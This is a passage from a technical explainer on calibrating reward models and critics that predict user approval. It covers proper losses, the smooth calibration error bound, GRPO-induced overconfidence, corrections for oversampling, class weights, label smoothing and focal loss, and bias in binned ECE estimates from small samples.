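The derivation assumes that the critic can give any score to any response, that it has unlimited ratings, and that training finds the lowest possible loss, none of which is true of a real network.

The first assumption can fail even in a very simple model with unlimited data. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability along an S-shaped curve. The example has one input, x. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The S-shaped curve can't follow these steps. The best fit gives a score of about 0.67 at x = 0.5, where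 the true rate is 0.5, and about 0.83 at x = 1.1, where the true rate is 1.

Logistic regression could have given every case a score of 0.5, which would have been perfectly calibrated. The fitted curve has a lower log loss because its gain in refinement outweighs its calibration error, as it does for the stretched critic.

Large networks are much more flexible, and their greater danger is overfitting. If a response in the training set has only one rating, and it is positive, then 100% of its ratings are positive. A network that can memorise the training set gets its lowest training loss by pushing the response's score towards 1, even if only 70% of users would approve. Its scores will be too extreme on new responses rated by the same users.

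This happened to the image classifiers of the 2010s. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence in its answers was close to its accuracy. The new network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, or reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim that these changes were the causes, but their training curves fit the overfitting explanation well. Late in training, the share of misclassified test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on test images rose, which means the network's probabilities were getting worse even as it chose the right category more often.

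Berta and colleagues found the same conflict in a newer analysis. As they trained an image classifier, the calibration and refinement parts of its validation loss were lowest at different times. The usual practice of stopping when the total loss is lowest is therefore optimal for neither. They propose stopping when refinement is best and correcting the scores afterwards, which gave a lower final loss across several types of model and data. The correction needs ratings of its own, which is a drawback for a critic with few ratings.

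### When a low loss does imply calibration

Later networks were often better calibrated than Guo and colleagues' results suggest. Błasiok and colleagues cite image classifiers and language models that were well calibrated after training, without any correction, even though they were far from predicting the true probability for each input. The researchers set out to explain how a model can be wrong about individual cases and still be calibrated.

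They start from the fact that a critic is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its scores would lower its expected loss. This follows from the split above, because the calibration part is the most that any such function could lower the loss. It holds for any strictly proper loss. Perfect calibration is a much weaker condition than having the lowest possible loss, because it compares the critic only with versions of itself whose scores have been passed through a function.

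No trained network meets the condition exactly, so Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version that considers only smooth adjustments. For log loss, these adjustments apply to the logit, t = ln(s/(1 − s)), which the network computes before converting it to a score s between 0 and 1. Each adjustment adds an amount η(t) to the logit. This amount must lie between −4 and 4, and its values at any two logits can't differ by more than the logits do. The post-processing gap is the most that any such adjustment can reduce expected log loss.

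They measure miscalibration in a similarly smoothed way. The smooth calibration error, or smCE, is the largest possible value of

|E[(Y − s)·w(t)]|,

where w(t) is a weight between −1 and 1 that changes at most a quarter as fast as t. If the scores are too high in one region and too low in another, w can be −1 in the first and 1 in the second, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling. But w can't switch sign abruptly between two neighbouring scores. The theorem is that

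2·smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 4·smCE.

If every response scores 0.9 and 70% of users approve, the smCE is 0.2. The theorem puts the gap between 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 and 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The actual gap is 0.154, which is how much the cross-entropy falls when every logit is lowered by 1.35, turning 0.9 into 0.7.

The left-hand inequality is more useful in training. If no smooth adjustment would reduce the loss by more than 0.005 nats, the smCE is at most 0.05. But because the inequality squares the smCE, even small possible reductions matter. A classifier whose loss of around 0.6 nats could fall by just 0.005 might still have a calibration error of five percentage points.

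The proof is short for the Brier score, for which Błasiok and colleagues define both quantities on the scores instead of the logits. Adding η(s) to every score lowers the expected Brier score by

2E[(Y − s)η(s)] − E[η(s)²].

The first term is at most 2·smCE, and the second only reduces the saving, so the gap is at most 2·smCE. For the lower bound, take any allowed weight function w and let β = E[(Y − s)w(s)]. Adding βw(s) to every score saves 2β² − β²E[w(s)²], which is at least β² because w lies between −1 and 1. This holds for every allowed w, so the gap is at least smCE².

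Because of smoothing, the theorem does not cover some errors. Suppose half of a critic's responses score 0.699 and users approve 40% of them, while the other half score 0.701 and users approve all of them. The ECE is 0.30, but the smCE is almost zero because no smooth weight can treat the two scores very differently. Ignoring this error is reasonable, since the critic is calibrated once its scores are rounded to 0.70. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* that nobody can estimate ordinary ECE reliably, even from infinite data, without assuming something about the shape of the calibration curve.

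A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns the expected loss over all responses, not the loss on the training set. When no adjustment would improve an overfitted critic's training loss, a large adjustment may still improve its loss on new responses. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why calibration differs between generations of networks. The image classifiers of the 2010s fitted small datasets completely, while large language models train on so much text, often using each passage only once, that their training and test losses are nearly the same.

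The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach a point where no smooth adjustment helps. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that it often should, since a deep network could make such an adjustment with a little extra computation, and good training is unlikely to leave out so easy an improvement. They prove it for an idealised kind of training that minimises the Brier score plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity. If any smooth adjustment adds at most one unit, it can't lower the Brier score by more than λ, since otherwise the adjusted model would have a lower total. The smCE is then at most √λ. The argument doesn't cover logistic regression, because a logistic curve is usually no longer logistic after adjustment. A critic that consists of one trained layer on top of a frozen language model is a logistic regression on that model's internal features, so it has the same limitation,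 though with thousands of features the misfit may be small.

### Calibration in current language models

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this theory to language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They tested it on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, using four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model should be right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence.

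Across more than 650 evaluations, the results largely followed the theory. Base models, which have only learned to predict text with cross-entropy, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters. Models trained further to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Comparing three versions of one Mistral model suggests that the training loss is a cause. The base version and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version then trained with direct preference optimisation. That method trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and doesn't use a proper loss for the text.

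Cross-entropy training was not enough to calibrate models that reasoned step by step before answering. On mathematics, base models became underconfident when they reasoned this way. Their most frequent answer was nearly always right, but its share of their sampled answers was well below 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted poor calibration in this setting because a model can only adjust its confidence in an answer if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer.

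Research from 2026 mostly agrees that post-training, the stage that turns pretrained models into assistants, harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) and *BaseCal* (2026) both review evidence that models become overconfident during this stage. However, models may still contain the information needed for calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models internally represent a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but the confidence they state in words clusters near the top of the scale and depends on an almost unrelated direction in the network's activity.

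Newer models aren't reliably better at stating probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. The most accurate model didn't have the best score, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence correctly. The Brier score measures refinement as well as calibration, so the ranking doesn't reflect calibration alone. But a reasonably accurate model that scores worse than this baseline must be badly miscalibrated.

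Given these results, a team that asks a chatbot to state the probability of approval should expect a number that is too high or too extreme. A critic with its own classification layer is less prone to this because cross-entropy training on ratings resets its scale. But that training may use only a few thousand ratings. Wang and colleagues' coding critic, for example, had survival labels for about 6,000 segments. A large model that passes over such a small set several times is more like the 2017 image classifiers than a language model in pretraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, still cites Guo and colleagues as a warning that a suitable loss doesn't guarantee calibrated results.

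### Rewarding a model for the probability it states

Some critics are language models that read the response, reason about it, and then write their score as text, such as 0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning would need a correct number for the model to imitate, and a single click doesn't supply one. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is a proper scoring rule with its sign reversed, the expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites more than a dozen papers that add such a term to the reward so that models will state their confidence in their own answers.

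*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to automated raters, language models that judge other models' responses. The raters compare two responses, A and B, and state the probability s that a randomly chosen person would prefer B. The Brier version of the reward is 1 − (s − Y)², where Y is 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. The log version is the logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. Li and colleagues prove that under the Brier reward, the best policy is always to state the true share of people who prefer B. The same holds under the log reward, except that they cap the stated probability just short of 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties.

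Li and colleagues tested this on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of the people were simulated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave preferences while playing different characters, such as a safety advocate or an everyday user. Each test comparison had ten votes, and they measured the mean squared error between the stated probability and the share of votes for B.

| Method | Error, Gemma-2-9B | Error, Qwen-2.5-7B |
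|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model for a probability | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Untrained model's internal probabilities, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |

The Brier reward did best on both models, which Li and colleagues attribute to the log reward's heavy penalties making training unstable. But simply rescaling the untrained model's probabilities also beat the log reward. An error of 0.076 is still large, since it means a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, and the randomness of ten votes can account for at most 0.025 of the 0.076.

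Li and colleagues also report ECE, but they calculate it against the majority's choice, so it is a poor test of whether raters predict the share of votes. If 70% of people prefer B in each of 100 comparisons, a perfect rater gives B a probability of 0.7 every time. The majority prefers B in all 100, so the perfect rater looks 30 points underconfident by this version of ECE.

Their most encouraging result for user ratings is that, with the same total number of labels, reinforcement learning on 50,000 comparisons with one label each worked better than fine-tuning on 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each. The training method differed as well as the data, but reinforcement learning also did worse with the 5,000 comparisons than with the 50,000. More varied examples apparently helped more than a precise target for each one, which suits user ratings because they usually come as one click per response.

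### How GRPO distorts a proper reward

A proper reward can still produce badly calibrated scores if the training algorithm changes the reward's scale. Li and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

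Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes overconfidence when outcomes are random. They made 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of a positive answer, and trained a minimal model to pick a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 using the log reward. With standard GRPO, the model learned to output 0.99 for every category above one half and 0.01 for every category below it, and its ECE was 0.239. Removing only the division lowered the ECE to 0.002. PPO and RLOO, which don't use this division, had ECEs of 0.005 and 0.002.

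The result held for a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell, using data from laboratory experiments. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy, counting any probability above 0.5 as a yes, was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

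To see why dividing causes this, suppose 70% of users approve of a response and the model's stated probabilities, s, cluster closely around 0.7. If the user approves, the reward is ln s, whose slope at 0.7 is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4. If the user disapproves, the reward is ln(1 − s), whose slope there has magnitude 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. Rewards within a group therefore vary about 7/3 times as much after a disapproval as after an approval. This difference makes the reward proper, because disapprovals are rarer but each has a correspondingly larger effect, so the two balance at 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same spread, which removes the extra weight on disapprovals.

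Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the target that training pursues instead. When groups are large, each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, the target becomes

0.7 × (7/3) / (0.7 × (7/3) + 0.3) ≈ 0.845.

As the stated probabilities move towards 0.845, the difference in spread grows, and the target rises to about 0.93 and then to 0.97, until the model reaches the top of the scale. Switching to the Brier reward doesn't help, because its slopes at 0.7 are 0.6 and 1.4, also in the ratio 3 to 7.

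Bereket and Leskovec trained models only with the log reward and predicted that the Brier reward would have the same problem. Ye and colleagues confirmed this in October 2026 by training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to forecast real events such as policy decisions. Under either reward, dividing by the standard deviation made both the Brier and log scores progressively worse, while the accuracy of the model's top choice didn't change significantly. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the stated probabilities were too extreme. By their formula, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another when there are more than two possible outcomes.

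If Li and colleagues kept the division, it may explain some of their raters' remaining error. Leaving it out does no harm in these experiments, so a team training a critic to output the probability of approval has little reason to keep it.

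## Resampled data, pairwise losses and other causes of a wrong scale

A critic can reach the lowest possible training loss and still output the wrong probability of approval, because training fits its score to the data and loss the developers chose. Several common choices that help a critic rank responses also change the scale of its scores. Some of these changes follow a known formula, so a team can reverse them without collecting more ratings.

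### Oversampling rare positives

When positive ratings are rare, developers often train on a mix that contains more of them. For P[Love], Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with a heart from 0.1% to 10%. A team can get such a mix by copying the positives or by discarding most of the negatives. Discarding saves a lot of computation. At the original rate, 100,000 hearts come with about 100 million other messages, and a 10% mix needs only 900,000 of those.

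Suppose a positive example enters the training set with probability k₁ and a negative one with probability k₀, whatever the prompt and response. Among many responses with approval probability p, a share p·k₁ enters as positives and a share (1 − p)·k₀ as negatives. A critic trained with cross-entropy learns the odds in that mix, which are

s/(1 − s) = (k₁/k₀) · p/(1 − p).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the correction:

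ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(k₁/k₀).

Oversampling raises the log-odds of every score by the same amount. The ratio k₁/k₀ can be calculated from the two base rates. The odds of a heart are 1/999 in live use and 1/9 in the training mix, so the training odds are 999/9 = 111 times too high, and the correction subtracts ln 111 ≈ 4.71 from the log-odds. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 1/111, a probability of 1/112, or about 0.9%.

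| Score after training on 10% positives | Actual probability at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

A score of 0.9 is only 12 times too high, so dividing every score by 111 would be wrong. For the same reason, a team must correct each score before averaging. The baseline chatbot's average P[Love] score was 0.0221, and correcting that average directly gives 0.02%, a fifth of the live rate. In an invented distribution where 1% of the responses score 0.9 and the rest about 0.013, the average is also 0.0221, but correcting each score first gives 0.09%. Oversampling alone could therefore explain why the average was 22 times too high and not 111 times.

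The derivation assumes that sampling depended only on the label. Suppose a team takes its hearted messages from a year of traffic and the rest from the last week. The critic can then learn that the style of last winter's chatbot predicts a heart, and no constant shift will remove that error.

The formula also assumes that the critic has learned the probabilities in the training mix correctly. It doesn't correct the model's other errors, as Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) point out in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*. A team with fresh ratings can use them to fit a correction instead, but the correction should take the log-odds as its input. Phelps and colleagues prove that Platt scaling, a popular method that fits a logistic curve, can't fully correct for undersampling if its input is the raw score, even when the model is otherwise perfect. The true relation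 is a straight line in the log-odds, so using the log-odds as the input solves the problem.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) reports a case where the formula failed. The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, and the extra positives came from SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones. A rough equivalent for a critic would be training on paraphrases of liked responses. The formula raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, while a curve fitted to held-out data cut it to 0.026.

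Liu attributes this to interpolation changing what the positives look like, which breaks the assumption about sampling. The trees' scores may also not have adjusted to the new base rate. Across all of Liu's experiments, duplicating positives raised the average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.064, whereas discarding negatives raised it to 0.186, although in theory both shift the log-odds equally. Discarding negatives leaves a smaller training set, which probably explains part of the difference. But a model that fits its training data very closely may also hardly change its scores when positives are duplicated, in which case subtracting the full shift would overcorrect.

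Oversampling may not improve ranking. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of this literature, describes a test of 1,566 medical prediction models in which resampling generally didn't raise the AUC and led to overestimated risks. According to the review, none of the 71 empirical studies it collected reports a measure of calibration. For a critic of rare events, saving computation is a better reason to resample than improving ranking.

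### Why a pairwise reward has no zero point

Many reward models never see an absolute rating, meaning a judgement of one response on its own. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher reward, r, which can be any number. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, write the loss for one comparison as

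−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the other one. This is ordinary cross-entropy for the event "A beats B".

Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, so that the model predicts a 73% preference for the first. Rewards of 5 and 4, or of −1 and −2, predict the same 73% and have the same loss. But the sigmoids of the individual rewards change from 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.99 and 0.98, or to 0.27 and 0.12, so they can't be read as approval probabilities.

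More comparisons wouldn't help, because prompts with very different approval rates can produce the same comparison data. In a simple example, two users judge responses A and B independently, and the pair enters the data only if exactly one response gets a thumbs-up. On an easy prompt, 95% of users approve of A and 90% approve of B. A wins with probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and B with probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, so A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. On a hard prompt, where only 10% approve of A and 5% approve of B, the probabilities are again 0.095 and 0.045.

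Statisticians often remove the ambiguity by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the rewards of all items to add up to zero. This makes the rewards unique, but a response with the average reward then gets a score of σ(0) = 0.5 whether users approve of 10% of responses or 90%.

The resulting error can be large. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the sigmoid to the rewards of an open model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The results averaged 0.90 on a set of answers of which 47% were correct. Correctness isn't user approval, but pairwise training does nothing to put the zero point in the right place for either.

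Sun and colleagues consider a different way to use comparisons: training a classifier to predict whether each response won. Its score can be read as the probability that a response beats a randomly chosen opponent. But every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the base rate is always 50%, however good or bad the responses are. They also study comparing responses to different prompts, which would put the prompts on a common scale. This would leave one unknown constant for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt, but determining it would still require an absolute rating.

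### Calibrated choices and graded labels

A reward model can be well calibrated for choosing between two responses without being calibrated for either one alone. Peng and colleagues report an ECE of only 2.76% for WildReward, the reward model they trained on real conversations. The model picked the better of two responses from a benchmark, with confidence σ(a·d + b), where d is the difference between the two scores. Peng and colleagues fitted a and b on half of the data and measured the ECE on the other half. Adding a constant to all of the model's scores would not change d or the ECE.

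Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, defining calibrated probabilities of rankings separately from calibrated scores of single items. They measured reward models' calibration at picking the best of four responses and found that the better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. This is useful evidence for a team that selects the best of several drafts, but not for one that shows a response only when its score passes a fixed cutoff.

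Finer labels don't necessarily supply a zero point either. Annotators often say how much better one response is, on a scale from "negligibly" to "significantly". Afsharrad and colleagues fit an ordinal model to such labels, with learned thresholds that divide the reward difference into levels. On new data it predicted the right level or an adjacent one about 85% of the time. But the thresholds apply to differences, so a constant added to both rewards still cancels. Simpler methods can make the pairwise probability wrong too. One method they describe trains the model as if "significantly better" meant a 95% preference and "negligibly better" meant 65%. The developers chose those percentages, so the model reproduces their guesses rather than the rate at which people actually prefer one response.

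Absolute labels can anchor the scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed range of ratings. When trained only on comparisons, the model moves the preferred response towards the top of the range and the other towards the bottom, even if both are good. Its developers therefore label some responses "good", "normal" or "bad" and train the model to keep those responses' ratings in the matching part of the range. The probability it gives to the "good" part could then serve as an approval score, provided that annotators label as good the same responses that users would approve of.

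WildReward was trained on absolute labels. Peng and colleagues sorted users' reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and trained the model with three cross-entropy terms for the probabilities that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The final score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected level. Levels 3 and 4 are positive, so the probability that the level is above 2 estimates how likely the reaction is to be positive. It would be a better candidate for an approval probability than the final score, but Peng and colleagues don't report its calibration.

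That probability would also reflect the base rate of their training set. In a first sample of follow-up messages, 1% were positive and 17% negative, so about one clear reaction in 18 was positive. By their figures, that share was nearly 30% in the finished training set. They had counted engaged follow-up questions as positive and added about 12,000 neutral cases in which the user's message closely resembled a nearby one with positive feedback. The additions depended on what the conversations were about, so the oversampling formula can't reverse them.

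### Class weights, label smoothing and focal loss

Developers can leave the data alone and change the loss instead. With class weights, each positive example counts ρ times as much as a negative one. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) derives the score that minimises the weighted loss,

s = ρp / (1 − p + ρp),

which raises the log-odds by ln ρ. This is the oversampling formula with ρ in place of k₁/k₀. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) considers a weight of 99 to 1, at which a response with a 1% chance of approval should score 0.5. The reversal can work well on real data: *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) used it to restore the calibration of a model that had learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays with weighted classes.

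Label smoothing replaces the ratings of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme targets. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) shows that this is the same as mixing the true probabilities with a uniform distribution. With two outcomes and a smoothing rate of β, the best score is

s = (1 − β)p + β/2.

At β = 0.1, a response that everyone approves of should score 0.95, and one with a 0.1% chance of a heart should score 0.051. The reverse formula is p = (s − β/2)/(1 − β). Any score below β/2 gives a negative probability, which is a sign that training didn't reach the minimum.

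Focal loss multiplies the log loss on each example by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability that the critic gave to the actual rating. Examples that the critic already predicts well therefore count for less. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that it isn't strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two outcomes, the best score is always too close to 0.5, except when the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. They also give a formula that recovers the true probability without changing the order of the scores. With two outcomes it becomes

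p/(1 − p) = [s/φ(s)] / [(1 − s)/φ(1 − s)], where φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) · v ln v.

For γ = 2, a score of 0.7 stands for a probability of about 0.91.

| True approval probability | Best score, positives weighted 10 to 1 | Best score, label smoothing at 0.1 | Best score, focal loss with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| 70% | 96% | 68% | 58% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% | 69% |

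Label smoothing and focal loss distort the probabilities of rare events most in relative terms, because even a small shift towards 50% multiplies a probability of 0.1% many times over.

Both methods nevertheless have a reputation for improving calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) recommends smoothing as a remedy for overconfident language models, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues discuss earlier evidence that focal loss gives reliable confidence. The likely explanation, which they offer for focal loss, is that the loss makes scores too moderate, which cancels the overfitting that makes them too extreme. Applying the formula to such a critic would undo the moderation and leave the scores too extreme, so a team should compare the scores with some ratings first.

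### Probabilities from answer tokens

Some teams use a general language model instead of training a critic. They show it the prompt and the response, ask whether the response is good, and offer the answers A for yes and B for no. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the team can read off the probabilities of A and B and rescale them to add up to 1. This takes a single pass through the model and needs no ratings.

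The result is the probability of a piece of text, and training on general text does little to make it match the approval rate in a particular product. A model without access to Meta's data has no information about how rare hearts are. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked a model with 27 billion parameters whether answers were correct and read the probabilities of its answer tokens. The ECE ranged from 0.09 on multiple-choice knowledge questions to 0.21 on programming problems. On mathematics, their fitted correction implies that a score of 0.9 corresponded to a probability of about 0.69.

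The order of the options also affects the score, because language models tend to favour one position. Suppose a model's score would be 0.7 without this bias, and the bias adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The score is then 0.86 when "yes" comes first and 0.46 when "no" does. Averaging the two scores gives 0.66, while averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives exactly 0.7. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests, using only one order lowered the model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on single answers and 8.8 points on pairs. Asking in both orders doubles the number of queries and doesn't correct overconfidence, which can be equally large in both orders.

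### Faults that need new ratings

A formula can correct for resampling, class weights, smoothing and focal loss because the developers know the setting they used and each true probability leads to a different score. If a critic has several of these distortions, the order of the corrections matters. If P[Love] had also used label smoothing at 0.1, the smoothing would have applied to the enriched data, so a team would have to reverse it before correcting for oversampling. Reversing the smoothing would change a score of 0.9 to 0.944, and the oversampling correction would then reduce it to 13%. If the team ignored the smoothing, it would get 7.5%.

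When the event is a click among all responses shown, the company can check these corrections against its product logs without collecting new ratings. The corrected scores for those responses should average to the live click rate, which the company already knows. If they don't, either the critic didn't learn the probabilities it was trained to predict, or the sampling depended on more than the label.

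No formula converts a pairwise reward into a probability of approval, because the comparisons contain no information about the level of approval. Answer-token probabilities and selectively added labels have errors of unknown size. In all these cases, a team needs absolute ratings from its own users to find out what a score means.

Even then, ratings can restore calibration without supplying the information that pairwise training left out. In the example of the easy and hard prompts, a reward model could give A the same reward on both prompts, and do the same for B. If the prompts are equally common, a curve fitted to absolute ratings would map A's reward to (95% + 10%)/2 = 52.5% and B's to 47.5%. Both scores would be calibrated, but a cutoff of 50% would show A on the hard prompt, where 90% of users dislike it, and block B on the easy one, where 90% approve. To tell the two prompts apart,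 the critic itself has to learn from absolute ratings of responses to many prompts.

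## Estimating calibration error from a small sample

Once a team has absolute ratings from its own users, it can check how far the critic's scores are from the true approval rates. It should use ratings that were not used in training, because an overfitted critic looks well calibrated on the examples it has memorised. Simple methods work well with a million ratings, but with a hundred, the most popular method can make a perfectly calibrated critic look badly miscalibrated.

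### Reliability diagrams and binned ECE

Critics rarely give the same score twice, so a team estimates the calibration curve, c(s), by grouping similar scores and plotting a reliability diagram:

1. Sort the rated responses by score and divide them into bins. The bins can have equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or hold equal numbers of responses.
2. For each bin, calculate the mean score and the share of positive ratings.
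3. Plot the share against the mean score, with one point per bin.

Binned ECE summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of responses in each bin:

binned ECE = Σ (n_k/n) · |share positive in bin k − mean score in bin k|,

where n_k is the number of responses in bin k and n is the total.

Here are eight rated responses, in order of score.

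| Score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rating minus score | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With two bins of four ratings each, the lower bin has a mean score of 0.35 and a positive share of 0.25, and the upper bin has 0.75 and 0.50. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.25, so the binned ECE is 0.175. With four bins of two, the same ratings give gaps of 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.15, and the binned ECE is 0.375, more than double the first estimate.

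Using too few bins can hide errors. With a single bin, the stretched critic from the first worked example would have a binned ECE of zero, because its average score equals the base rate, even though every score is off by 0.1. Using too many bins makes each bin's share depend on only a few ratings. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes the same two sources of error, sampling noise and opposite gaps that cancel within a bin.

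ECE can also be misleadingly low when positive ratings are rare. Meta's P[Love] scores were about 22 times too high on average, but the difference was only 0.021, which would look like excellent calibration in most research papers. A critic that gave every message a score of zero would have an ECE of 0.001.

### Why a perfect critic looks miscalibrated

Suppose a critic is perfectly calibrated and all its scores are close to 0.5. A team collects 100 ratings and sorts them into ten bins of ten. In each bin, the number of positive ratings follows the same distribution as the number of heads in ten coin tosses. The chance of exactly five is only 25%. There is a 41% chance of four or six, which gives a gap of 0.1, a 23% chance of three or seven, which gives 0.2, and an 11% chance of something more extreme. The average gap is

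10⁻¹ · E|heads − 5| = 0.123.

The expected binned ECE is therefore about 0.12 when the true ECE is zero. Some bins have too many positive ratings and others too few, but these errors don't cancel because ECE uses their absolute values. Averaging over ten bins makes the estimate vary less but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

The bias depends mainly on the number of ratings in each bin. For m ratings with an approval rate of c, it is roughly 0.8 × √(c(1 − c)/m), so halving it takes four times as many ratings per bin.

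| Number of bins | Expected binned ECE, 100 ratings | Expected binned ECE, 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.188 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.123 |

*Every entry is for a perfectly calibrated critic with scores near 0.5, so the correct answer is always zero.*

The bias nearly disappears when calibration is bad. If users approve 80% of the responses that the critic scores at 0.5, the true ECE is 0.30 and the expected estimate with bins of ten ratings is 0.301. A bin's approval share almost never falls below 0.5 by chance, so taking the absolute value changes very little. A binned ECE of 0.30 from 100 ratings is therefore good evidence of a problem, whereas a perfectly calibrated critic would get 0.12 on average.

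### Choosing bins and correcting the bias

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, work out how to balance the two kinds of error. With B bins and n ratings, the error from grouping different scores together shrinks in proportion to 1/B if the calibration curve has no steep jumps, while the sampling error is proportional to √(B/n). The total is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n. This suggests about five bins for 100 ratings and ten for 1,000, though the theory doesn't fix the exact multiple. The total error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many ratings.

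In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) measured the bias for realistic models by simulating data with a known calibration error. They fitted two smooth curves to the outputs of each of ten image classifiers, one for how often the model gave each level of confidence and one for how accurate it was at that level. They treated these curves as the truth, so they could calculate the true error exactly, draw artificial samples of any size, and measure how far each estimator was from the true error, averaged over 1,000 samples. They defined calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

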